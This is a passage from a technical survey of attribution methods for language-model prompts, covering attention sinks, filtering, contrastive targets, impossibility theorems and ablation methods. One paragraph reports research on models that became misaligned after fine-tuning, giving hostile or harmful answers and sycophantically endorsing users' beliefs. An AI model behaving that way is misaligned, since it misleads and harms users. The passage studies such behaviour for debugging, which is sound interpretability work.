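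A similar failure occurs when software saves memory by keeping only the most recent part of a long text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), prediction errors increase by orders of magnitude when the software drops the first few tokens, and keeping four of them solves the problem.

### Whether a sink carries information

A model can need a token that holds no information about the prompt. The start marker cannot hold any when it is in its usual place at the beginning, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vectors at the first position are therefore the same whatever text follows, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tested sinks by trying to predict a text's topic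 from the vectors at different positions. Predictions from the positions that received the most attention were no better than chance.

Other experiments show that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), shrinking the vectors that heads read from the sink steadily worsened the model's predictions. The researchers concluded that these vectors counteract noise from tokens that receive little attention. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that audio and video models did worse after researchers removed the dominant components of the sinks' key vectors, which determine how much attention a position attracts. The researchers took this as evidence that the key vectors carry meaningful information. But the removal also greatly reduced attention to the sinks, so the models may have done worse because the sinks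 could no longer absorb spare attention. Both results are consistent with a start marker that does the same job in every prompt.

Zhu and colleagues let the start marker attend to the whole prompt at one layer, without retraining the model or changing its architecture. With this change, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B on four tests with images and text rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. The marker can therefore store useful information, though not when the model runs normally.

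Unlike the first token, sinks later in the prompt can attend to the text before them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens other than the start marker that become sinks in the middle layers, just as the first token begins to draw less attention. A skip list of special markers would miss these sinks, but adding them would be risky because a sink in the middle of the patient's details may hold some of those details.

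### Attention and gradient scores can disagree

Research on attention sinks does not establish whether a start marker will have a high attribution score. Suppose a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.80 and the glucose reading "148" a weight of 0.05, and that the value is 0.01 for the marker and 1 for "148". The marker then contributes 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the head's output, while "148" contributes 0.05, about six times as much, despite receiving one sixteenth of the attention.

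*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token that ends each piece of text. The paper also calculated the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, so slightly more or less attention to it would have changed the loss very little.

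*TokenSeek* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares attention and gradients as measures of token importance. Its method uses both to pick the most important tokens, then saves memory during fine-tuning by updating the model on only those. In the paper's training example, attention scores were highest at the start of the text and gradient scores were highest in the response at the end. However, these were gradients of the training loss, measured just before the final layer, where each position in the response receives the error from its own next-token prediction. Large gradients in the response are therefore unsurprising. The example shows that the two measures can differ, but not how the tokens of a prompt would score for one particular answer.

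Sinks can also have unusually large gradients. When many later positions attend to the first token, backpropagation sends part of each position's gradient back to it. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) measured the gradient of the training loss at the input to the attention heads. In models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

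Most of this excess disappears when the gradient passes back through the normalisation step before the attention heads. That step rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, and during backpropagation it shrinks the gradient roughly in proportion to the vector's original size. The first token's vector is extremely large, so its gradient shrinks the most. An analyst could therefore find an enormous gradient for the start marker when measuring inside the attention block, but an ordinary one when measuring just outside it.

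The position of the strongest sink does not fully determine where gradients are large. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the researchers inserted an end-of-text marker further along in the text. In standard models, this marker replaced the first position as the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of cases, but gradients at the first position were still amplified by a factor of 24 to 29.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to chat prompts. On average, template tokens received 36% of the attribution, much of it on the start marker, compared with 25% for the user's question and 10% for the system prompt. The rest went to words the model had already generated. High attention therefore goes with a negligible gradient in BERT but a large share of the attribution in these chat prompts, so an analyst has to calculate the scores to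 find out which case applies.

### Four kinds of filtering

Researchers use "excluding" or "skipping" for four different operations. Only the first changes what the model computes for the prompt under study.

| Operation | Example | Effect on the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| deleting tokens from the input | run the prompt without its start marker | the model processes a different prompt, so any score can change |
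| holding tokens fixed | replace words of the prompt but never the start marker | scores can change, depending on the method |
| hiding tokens in the display | colour only the facts about the patient | scores stay the same |
| dropping tokens and renormalising | rescale the remaining shares to add up to 100% | scores stay the same but shares rise |

Deleting a token is a form of ablation, suited to testing whether the model's output depends on that token. Deleting one to make a heatmap easier to read is a mistake, because the new scores explain the model's response to a different prompt. If every training sequence included a start marker, deleting it may also make the model's predictions much worse.

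Holding skipped tokens fixed affects methods that change many tokens together, such as LIME and integrated gradients. It makes no difference to gradient times input, which already measures each token's gradient with all the others at their real values. Captum's skip option for gradient methods only discards the skipped tokens' scores, so integrated gradients still changes those tokens along its path. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used both LIME and integrated gradients. Its skip tokens stayed fixed during LIME's replacements, but if it relied on Captum's option for integrated gradients, the tokens still changed there and only their scores were discarded.

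In *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the analyst chooses which tokens to explain and explicitly holds the others fixed. The method replaces all the chosen tokens with end-of-text markers, measures how much the log-probability of the model's response falls, and divides this difference among the chosen tokens. All other tokens get a score of zero by construction.

A token excluded from the attribution scores zero even if it influences the output. In one example, a passage names the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which of the two the model should use. If the analyst held that phrase fixed and attributed the answer only to the names, the phrase would score zero even though the answer depends on it.

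Few studies report results both with and without the excluded tokens. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* makes a similar comparison, but it excludes the model's own earlier output instead of the template. The researchers first scored the prompt and the earlier output together. They then held the earlier output fixed, so only the prompt tokens could receive attribution. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of prompt tokens was 0.63, and on average the rankings shared only about three of their top five tokens.

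If the researchers had only dropped the scores of the earlier output, the ranking of the prompt tokens could not have changed. Two papers can therefore "exclude" the same tokens and still report different words as most important, because one held the tokens fixed and the other dropped their scores.

### How renormalising can reverse a comparison

Dropping tokens and renormalising preserves the order of the remaining tokens within one prompt. It can still reverse a comparison between two prompts or two models. Suppose an analyst gives the same prompt to two models and finds these attribution shares:

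| Part of the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| template | 60% | 10% |
| instruction | 20% | 40% |
| context | 5% | 30% |
| question | 15% | 20% |

The question's share of the attribution is larger in model B (20%) than in model A (15%). The analyst then drops the template and the instruction. In model A, the context and question together accounted for 20% of the attribution, so the question's new share is 15 ÷ 20 = 75%. In model B, they accounted for 50%, so the question's new share is 20 ÷ 50 = 40%.

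| Part of the prompt | Model A, filtered | Model B, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| context | 25% | 60% |
| question | 75% | 40% |

The question now has a much larger share in model A. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the question with the whole prompt, and the second compares it only with the context. A researcher who published only the second table might conclude that model A relies more on the user's question, and readers could not tell that 80% of model A's attribution was missing.

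The unfiltered table also has a weakness, because Model A's large template share lowers every other share. If most of that template share falls on a start marker, the question's low share may be weak evidence of how the model uses the question. Reporting the groups separately avoids the need to choose a single denominator. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) reports the mean score of the task's input tokens, the mean score of the tokens that the prompt adds around them, and the ratio between the two. Taking means also corrects for group length.

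### When to filter

Filtering is easiest to defend when the excluded tokens are the same in every prompt being compared. A hospital that uses the same template and instruction for 500 patients can exclude both when studying which patient details have the highest scores. It can't exclude the instruction when comparing two versions of it, because the instruction is then what varies. It also shouldn't exclude the template when comparing two models with different chat formats. In the example above, the biggest difference between the models is that 60% of model A's attribution falls on the template.

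The analyst should also choose the exclusion rule before seeing the scores, for example by using a published list of token types. An analyst who instead removes whichever tokens score highest could delete any inconvenient result.

A fixed list cannot easily cover sinks in the middle of a text, because their positions vary. A rule based on attention could identify them without using the attribution scores. Su and colleagues classify a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by a chosen factor, which one study set at 1,000. The factor has to suit the length of the prompt. In a prompt of 60 tokens, no token can receive more than 60 times the average, so a factor of 1,000 would never identify a sink. Even with a suitable factor, the rule could remove a token that holds information about the patient.

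Whatever the rule, the analyst should report the results with and without the excluded tokens, name the operation used to exclude them, and print the exact list. The filter is harmless if the conclusion stays the same, but if the conclusion reverses, readers need to know that it depends on the filter.

Filtering is most harmful when the excluded tokens are causing the problem. Hugging Face warns that using another model's formatting markers can drastically reduce a model's performance. A developer who has done this by accident might find a clue in unusual scores on those markers, but a heatmap that leaves out all template tokens would hide them.

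Filtering out tokens also does not change the target. If the target is the log-probability of "HIGH", the score for the token "148" still combines its effect on the answer's format with its effect on which answer the model chooses, even if the heatmap hides the instruction.

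## The view that the question should be made contrastive

Some researchers change the target instead of filtering the scores. They accept that a large score on "Answer HIGH or LOW" helps explain why the model wrote "HIGH", but ask why it wrote "HIGH" rather than "LOW". An instruction that favours both words equally does not help answer that question.

In the earlier notation, the probability of "HIGH" is F × q, where F is the chance that the model uses the required format and q is the chance that it then chooses "HIGH". The probability of "LOW" is F × (1 − q). Subtracting their logarithms gives the log-odds:

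log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" = log(F × q) − log(F × (1 − q)) = log q − log(1 − q)

F drops out. The table applies both targets to the invented figures used earlier for the running prompt.

| Prompt | Log-probability of "HIGH" | Log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" |
|---|---|---|
| complete | −0.24 | 1.39 |
| without the instruction and question | −3.22 | 1.39 |
| with a glucose reading of 90 instead of 148 | −1.22 | −0.85 |

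Removing the instruction and question has the largest effect on the log-probability but no effect on the log-odds. Changing the glucose reading lowers the log-odds by 2.2, which is enough to change the answer.

### The contrastive gradient

Yin and Neubig introduced this approach for language models, borrowing the idea of contrastive explanation from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In their opening example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input highlights "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but doesn't favor "barking" over "crying" or "walking". Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it chose "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop".

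To calculate such scores, let S_A be the model's output for the chosen word, such as its logit, and S_B the output for the alternative, which Yin and Neubig call the foil. The contrastive target is S_A − S_B, and its gradient for token *i* is

gᵢ* = ∂(S_A − S_B)/∂xᵢ

The two scores then have the same form as before:

contrastive gradient norm of token *i* = |gᵢ₁*| + |gᵢ₂*| + … + |gᵢd*|

contrastive gradient times input of token *i* = xᵢ · gᵢ*

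One backward pass is still enough. For gradient times input, the contrastive score equals the token's score for A minus its score for B, so an analyst who has both heatmaps can subtract one from the other. Subtraction doesn't work for gradient norms. If a token's gradient is (3, 1) for A and (1, 3) for B, both L1 norms are 4 and their difference is 0, but the difference between the gradients is (2, −2), which has an L1 norm of 4. Subtracting the norms would hide that the token matters a great deal to the choice between A and B.

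### What cancels and what remains

A small example shows which instructions lose their scores. Suppose two possible answers have the logits

logit A = s + u × c

logit B = s

with s = 5, u = 2 and c = 3. Here s is a format instruction that raises both answers equally, c is a piece of content, and u is an instruction that gates the content, as in the earlier toy model. Gradient times input gives these scores:

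| Token | Target: logit A | Target: logit B | Target: logit A − logit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| format instruction s | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| gating instruction u | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| content c | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The contrastive target cancels the format instruction's attribution but correctly keeps that of the gating instruction u, because without u the two answers would tie. The attribution share of u rises from 35% to 50%. An analyst who adopts a contrastive target to remove large instruction scores may therefore find that some remain. In the running prompt, "Answer HIGH or LOW" mostly sets the format, while "Classify the patient's risk of diabetes" determines which facts about the patient count, so the latter could keep a large score.

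For its effects to cancel completely, s must also change both logits by the same amount. If s raised logit A by 5 and logit B by 4, the contrast would give s a score of 1, which would correctly show that s favors A over B.

Using the log-probability of A as the target doesn't have the same effect. Softmax cancels an influence that raises every logit in the vocabulary equally, but s raises only the two permitted answers, so it takes probability away from all other words. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 other words, each with a logit of 0. The model then gives A a probability of 54%, B 0.1% and the other words 45%. Under this target, s scores 2.3 and u and c score 2.7 each, so the format instruction looks almost as important as the content. Subtracting the log-probability of B removes the softmax's shared denominator and restores the scores of 0 for s and 6 each for u and c.

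In general, when the target is the log-probability of A, s has a score of s × (1 − F), which is small if the model already gives the permitted answers nearly all the probability. This happened in the diabetes study by Liu and colleagues, where "HIGH" and "LOW", with their spelling variants, together received at least 99.9% of the probability on average for every model. Log-probability and log-odds then give similar attribution shares, unless the model is also almost certain which of the two answers to give. The contrast makes more difference when the target would otherwise be a raw logit, or when the model might well write something other than a permitted answer.

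### The original tests

Yin and Neubig first checked whether contrastive scores pick out the word that settles a grammatical choice. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", where the deciding word is "teenagers". For each pair, they ranked the tokens before the differing word by score and took the reciprocal of the deciding word's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The table shows their results averaged over 11 kinds of sentence pair, for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

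| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ablation of single tokens | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

The contrast helps every method on average, but it improves the gradient methods only modestly. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input does no better than random scores, and it beats the ordinary version on only 3 of the 11 kinds of pair.

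On GPT-2, contrastive gradient times input did better than the ordinary version on seven kinds of pair and worse on four. In those four, the deciding word comes just before the word to be predicted, as in "that grocery store", where "that" requires a singular noun. Ordinary gradient times input tends to favour the last token whatever the question, so it succeeds on these pairs for the wrong reason. For "teenagers" and similar cases, where the evidence is about three tokens back, the contrast raised the average from 0.50 to 0.86. Yin and Neubig also found that, for most methods, the advantage of the contrast grew with the distance to the evidence. This is encouraging for chat prompts, where the facts usually come well before the assistant header, but the test sentences were only a few words long.

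They then tested whether the scores help people predict what a model will write. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which one GPT-2 gave a higher probability. They guessed correctly 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. Making ablation contrastive raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. It also raised the share of ablation explanations the students called useful from 46.5% to 64.9%, so people may find contrastive explanations more convincing than the small gain in accuracy justifies.

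*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applied the same logit difference to methods that break a logit down into contributions from the input tokens. The contrast is a choice of which output quantity to explain, so it works with almost any attribution method.

### Contrasts in longer prompts

*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of contrastive attribution to longer prompts. It tested whether a model relies more on the relevant words of a new question when the solved examples in the prompt include reasoning before each answer, as in chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 50 questions from each of four sets: film review excerpts, coin flips, school maths and common-sense questions. Each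 prompt had eight solved examples, either with or without reasoning. The researchers calculated the gradient norm and gradient times input for the first token of the final answer, in both ordinary and contrastive versions.

For film reviews and coin flips, the alternative was the opposite answer, such as "negative" for "positive". Answers in the other two sets have no natural opposite, so the researchers used the correct answer as the alternative when the model was wrong and calculated no contrastive score when it was right. GPT-J solved only one or two of the 50 maths problems, so the contrastive results for maths come almost entirely from wrong answers.

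The scores of the relevant words fell on all four sets and with all four methods, although the researchers had expected reasoning to raise them. They suggest that the longer prompts and the model's own reasoning spread the scores over more tokens, a problem that a contrastive target doesn't solve. With reasoning, the scores varied less when the researchers reworded the questions or sampled new answers, although GPT-Neo did not clearly show this for reworded coin-flip questions. In the one film review whose heatmaps they print, the tokens just before the answer still had the strongest scores when the examples contained no reasoning, including in the contrastive heatmaps, so contrasting the answers does not always shift the strongest scores away from the end of the prompt.

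*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine hundreds of failures on standard benchmarks. For each failure, it explained why the model preferred its first wrong token to one that would have led to a correct answer. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary and told the model not to use commas. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. A negative score here means that a token favours "and". The word "commas" had a clear negative score in the 4-billion-parameter version but none in the small model. The contrast kept the instruction in the explanation because, in this case, the instruction is what should separate the two outputs.

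The same case shows that choosing a good target does not make up for a poor method. When Tan and colleagues used a plain gradient to explain the choice between the comma and "and", the highest scores went to words that described the itinerary, such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Relevance propagation gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

Start-of-text markers and other special tokens often kept very large scores under the contrast, so Tan and colleagues excluded them before scaling the heatmaps. A model can tend to favour one word over another whatever the prompt, and the attribution can assign part of that preference to a marker that appears in every prompt. In one maths error, the start marker and other internal biases accounted for most of the preference for the wrong token, while the reasoning in the text contributed very little. Users of a contrastive target may therefore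 still have to decide whether to filter out special tokens.

### The clinical risk study

Liu and colleagues had an unusually clear alternative because their prompt allowed only "HIGH" and "LOW". Their log-odds target pools the spelling variants of each word, so the scores don't reflect the model's choice between "HIGH" and "High". Comparing heatmaps with and without the sentence about equal costs adds a second contrast, between two prompts instead of two answers. Such paired prompts can also serve as baselines.

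Across all 768 patients, the added sentence lowered the median log-odds of "HIGH" in each of the four models. They fell most in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, by 1.125, which cuts the odds to about a third. In that model's heatmaps, which cover only one patient, "148" and "diabetes" also shifted towards "LOW".

The study also shows why a contrastive target can be better than excluding all instructions. When the researchers raised the stated cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, the same Llama model's log-odds of "HIGH" rose by 0.71 on average. With one paraphrase of the instruction they rose by only 0.18, and with another they fell by 0.14. The instruction's wording evidently influences the diagnosis, and its score remains visible with a contrastive target.

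### Comparing whole responses

Many questions about language models concern behaviour that extends over a whole response, such as flattery or bad advice. For these questions, the target can be the log-probability of one complete response minus that of another. Nguyen and colleagues use this target with integrated gradients, comparing a desirable and an undesirable answer to the same question.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI averaged such comparisons over many pairs of responses. One of their models, trained on inaccurate health information, sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs from this model, each with an acceptable and a misaligned response to the same prompt. They collected another 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's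 beliefs when it shouldn't have.

They scored learned internal features instead of prompt tokens. For each feature, they multiplied the gradient in the feature's direction by the difference between the feature's current and average activity, and averaged the result over the prompt tokens. They then subtracted the score for the acceptable response from the score for the misaligned one. They expected this to reduce the weight of whatever the two responses had in common, such as their topic.

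The researchers strengthened or weakened each of the 100 features with the largest differences while a model was writing. More of these features changed the model's behaviour than in a comparison group of 100, chosen because their activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The same feature, linked to provocative language, came first for both models. This is better causal evidence than a heatmap provides, but it is about features, not individual prompt tokens. A feature can recur in thousands of prompts, so its scores can be averaged, but the score for the word "148" in one patient's record can't be, so it may be much noisier.

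Shared causes also cancel less completely when whole responses are compared. If two responses begin with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words are identical and drop out of the difference. After the first word that differs, the model predicts each word from different preceding text. If one response is also much longer, it adds more terms to the target, and an instruction such as "write in formal English" may keep a large score only because it influenced more words.

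### How the alternative shapes the answer

A contrastive explanation is only as good as the alternative. In the running prompt, each alternative to "HIGH" raises a different question:

| Alternative to "HIGH" | What the contrast asks | Tokens that should matter |
|---|---|---|
| "LOW" | why the model considers the risk high | facts about the patient |
| "high" | why the model used capitals | "HIGH or LOW" in the instruction |
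| "The" | why the model gave a one-word answer | the instruction and the question |

The influence of a format instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters, cancels out only when the alternative token also follows it. If an analyst automatically picks the second most likely token, that token could be the same answer in lowercase, and the attribution would then explain the capital letters rather than the choice of answer.

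Yin and Neubig used this dependence by comparing a chosen word with thousands of alternatives and grouping those with similar contrastive scores. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "American". GPT-2 evidently used different parts of the text to rule out each group, so no single heatmap could explain why it wrote "black".

The choice of alternative matters less when the alternatives answer the same question. Tan and colleagues tried three more pairs of tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. The two findings are compatible because different corrections of one error have more in common than a colour and a nationality do. An analyst can check how much the choice matters by repeating the analysis with several reasonable alternatives.

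Often there is no suitable alternative. Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong token put the model back on a correct path. They could not find such a token for 67% of failures in following instructions and 68% of failures in long tasks with tools. The figure was lower in maths (38%) and programming (37%), but in another 43% of programming failures they could not even identify the token at which the model went wrong. A looser requirement would have kept more cases, but the explained failures are a selected group in which changing one token was enough to correct the model. An open-ended request, such as a request for diet advice, may have thousands of acceptable replies and no obvious opposite.

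Trying to solve this problem by contrasting the chosen word with all other words at once brings the format instruction back. In the worked example with 50,000 other words, the log-odds of A against everything else give s a score of 5.0, the same as the raw logit, because almost all the competing probability belongs to words that break the format.

A contrastive target also hides causes that the two answers share, even important ones. Suppose a system prompt tells a model that it is a clinical decision support system. Without this sentence, the model would advise the user to see a doctor. If the sentence contributes equally to "HIGH" and "LOW", it scores zero in the contrast between them. A hospital that wants to know why the model gives a diagnosis at all would miss the most important line in the prompt. It would need a second target, the log-odds of "HIGH" and "LOW" together against all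 other words. Reporting the two sets of scores separately shows which tokens led the model to classify the patient and which led it to choose "HIGH".

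## The view that direct tests should replace attribution scores

An analyst can test whether the sentence "Answer HIGH or LOW" affected the model's answer by deleting it from the prompt, running the model again and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. This measures the effect of a real edit, whereas a gradient score extrapolates from tiny changes to embeddings. Some researchers conclude that analysts should make such edits instead of using attribution scores.

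### Why scores can fail to predict behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) supports this view with a proof that scores from a large family of methods can be no better than guessing for working out how a model responds to changes in its input. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features. A feature is any number in the input, such as one component of an embedding.

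The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

There are also two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some interval around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that show whatever behaviour the user asks about inside the interval and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

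Two models with one feature show why the scores fail. The feature's value is x = 1, and the baseline is x = 0. Model A outputs 2x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 2 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 2 in both. Yet a small increase in x raises A's output but lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any score and any two behaviours inside the interval. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, and a more general version covers groups of features, such as the components of a token's embedding.

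The theorem applies to two common tasks. One is deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which matters to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The other is deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all, for example whether a model that reads X-rays uses a watermark.

"Guesswork" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide whether a model's output increases or decreases with a feature. The rule has one success rate for increasing models and another for decreasing models, each measured on the model of that kind where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and always answering "increasing" gives 100% and 0%, so the two rates add up to 100% in either case. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can achieve a higher total.

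Because this is a worst-case result, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing on almost all of them. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method they tried was close to guessing on images.

### What the theorem leaves open

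The theorem does not apply to gradient times input because the proof uses completeness, which the method lacks in general. In the toy model f = u × c, for example, its scores added up to twice the output. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make the method reliable. The plain gradient correctly identifies whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature, but this guarantee doesn't cover deleting an instruction, which is not a small change.

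The theorem also doesn't imply that every attribution is wrong. The score of 2 in the example is the correct difference between the current input and the baseline. The mistake is to infer from it what a small change would do, though in a linear model even that inference is correct. Nor does the theorem show that integrated gradients misleads anyone about a particular chat model. It rules out a guarantee for users who know nothing about the model except the scores, so it doesn't apply to an analyst who has also checked scores against edits on hundreds of similar prompts.

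Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. They prove that this works if the output cannot change too abruptly, but it can take many runs. In their example, the user wants to know whether changing the features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Detecting this at least 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs with ten features, though their formula gives only five for a single feature. Someone debugging a prompt usually has a few specific edits in mind and needs only one more run per edit to compare next-token probabilities.

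### Removing tokens singly and together

The simplest systematic test is leave-one-out, which removes each token in turn:

leave-one-out score of token *i* = P(response | prompt) − P(response | prompt without token *i*)

Leave-one-out takes 61 runs for the 60-token version of the running prompt. It can miss important tokens when they overlap in meaning. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, give the example of a request for a story about a doctor and his patient. Removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes little because the model can infer one from the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words low scores and may rank "his" first.

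JoPA, the proposed alternative, looks for a set of tokens whose joint removal makes the original response least likely. The user chooses the size of the set. For a set of three, JoPA calculates one gradient and starts with the three tokens that have the largest values. It then repeatedly swaps a token in the set for one outside it, choosing tokens with larger gradients more often, and keeps the swap if the response becomes less likely. Checking every set of three in a 60-token prompt would take 34,220 runs, so JoPA uses the gradient to narrow the search, then chooses which tokens to report by removing them and measuring the effect.

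The table shows how masking three tokens chosen by each method affected Llama 2 7B. Each figure is the original response's average probability per token after masking, divided by its value before masking. Lower figures mean the chosen tokens mattered more.

| Tokens chosen by | General instructions | News | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
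| leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| JoPA | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

JoPA has an advantage because its search directly minimises the quantity in the table, but its choices also changed the wording and meaning of newly generated responses the most. In the news column, leave-one-out did little better than chance and worse than integrated gradients. With Vicuna, however, it came close to JoPA on the same news prompts (0.38 against 0.32), so how much overlapping words harm leave-one-out depends on the model.

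JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for Captum's leave-one-out. Chang and colleagues say Captum is slow because it processes the response one token at a time, so a faster implementation might narrow the gap. JoPA also returns only a set of tokens, without showing how much each one contributed, and its search may stop at a set that no single swap improves even though a better set exists.

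### Replacing tokens

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical prompt, so some methods replace the word instead. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) takes replacements from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. At each step, the method replaces a random 30% of the tokens and measures how much the probability of the next word falls. If the fall is large, it raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the scores of the rest. It stops when it can replace most of the low-scoring tokens and the original next word is still among the model's top three candidates.

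In one prompt, a traveller arrives in Tennessee, mentions a phone call and then describes staying in a favourite city. The model continues with "Nashville". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", while integrated gradients gave weight to "Tennessee" but also to the irrelevant sentence about the call.

Zhao and Shan compared attribution methods on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. One of their tests damages each token's embedding in proportion to the token's attribution score and measures how much the model's predictions change. The table gives the average result for each task as the logarithm of its ratio to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random.

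| Method | Related word pairs | Questions about stories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient times input | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| integrated gradients | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ReAGent | 5.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Plausible replacements mainly saved time. With RoBERTa's suggestions, the method stopped after 108 to 364 steps on average, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 steps for random words. Random words gave better results on the damage test for all six models, but not on a companion test of whether high-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. Plausible replacements can also understate the importance of words in instructions. If RoBERTa changes "Answer HIGH or LOW" to "Choose HIGH or LOW", the instruction still works, so "Answer" gets a low score even if the model would fail without any such verb.

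Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, consider every possible replacement instead of a sample. Their score compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown:

score of token *i* = log P(response | prompt) − log P(response | prompt with token *i* unknown)

To calculate the second term, they replace the token with each word in the vocabulary and take a weighted average of the response's probabilities. Each word's weight is its probability given the text before and after it, which they derive from the model's next-token probabilities using Bayes' rule. Suppose only two glucose readings could fit the running prompt, "148" with a weight of 0.25 and "90" with a weight of 0.75. If the probability of "HIGH" is 0.78 with "148" and 0.29 with "90", the average is 0.41, and "148"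 scores log(0.78 ÷ 0.41), or about 0.64.

This score measures how much a token adds to what the model could predict from the rest of the prompt. If the model predicts with certainty that a template marker will appear in its position, the marker scores zero, even if deleting it would ruin the answer. Words that label parts of a prompt can still score highly, as "Question" and "Sentence" often did in tests of eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts.

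In one case, the score led to a useful edit. Llama 3.2 1B gave a muddled reply to a prompt that labelled its text "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, which means the reply would have been more likely with other tokens there. The researchers changed the label to "Sentence", which had a higher probability under the model, and got a coherent answer. However, the method takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, scoring all 60 positions of the running prompt would mean evaluating about three million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest considering only the most probable replacements, but have not yet tested this.

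### Learning to predict ablations

An analyst with thousands of prompts may be unable to run dozens of ablations on each. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pay most of the cost in advance. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each attention head as a sign of influence:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts with the model's responses. For each example, make 32 random ablations in which every token of the supplied material has a 50% chance of removal. To remove a token, stop all later positions from attending to it in every layer.
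2. Record the probability of the original response after each ablation.
3. Give each attention head a coefficient, and adjust the coefficients until the weighted attention to the remaining tokens predicts these probabilities as well as possible.
4. For a new prompt, add up each token's attention weights, multiplied by the learned coefficients.

Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass. The results were about as accurate as those from running many ablations on each new example. Compared with running 32 ablations per prompt, this method uses fewer model runs in total after about 2,000 prompts.

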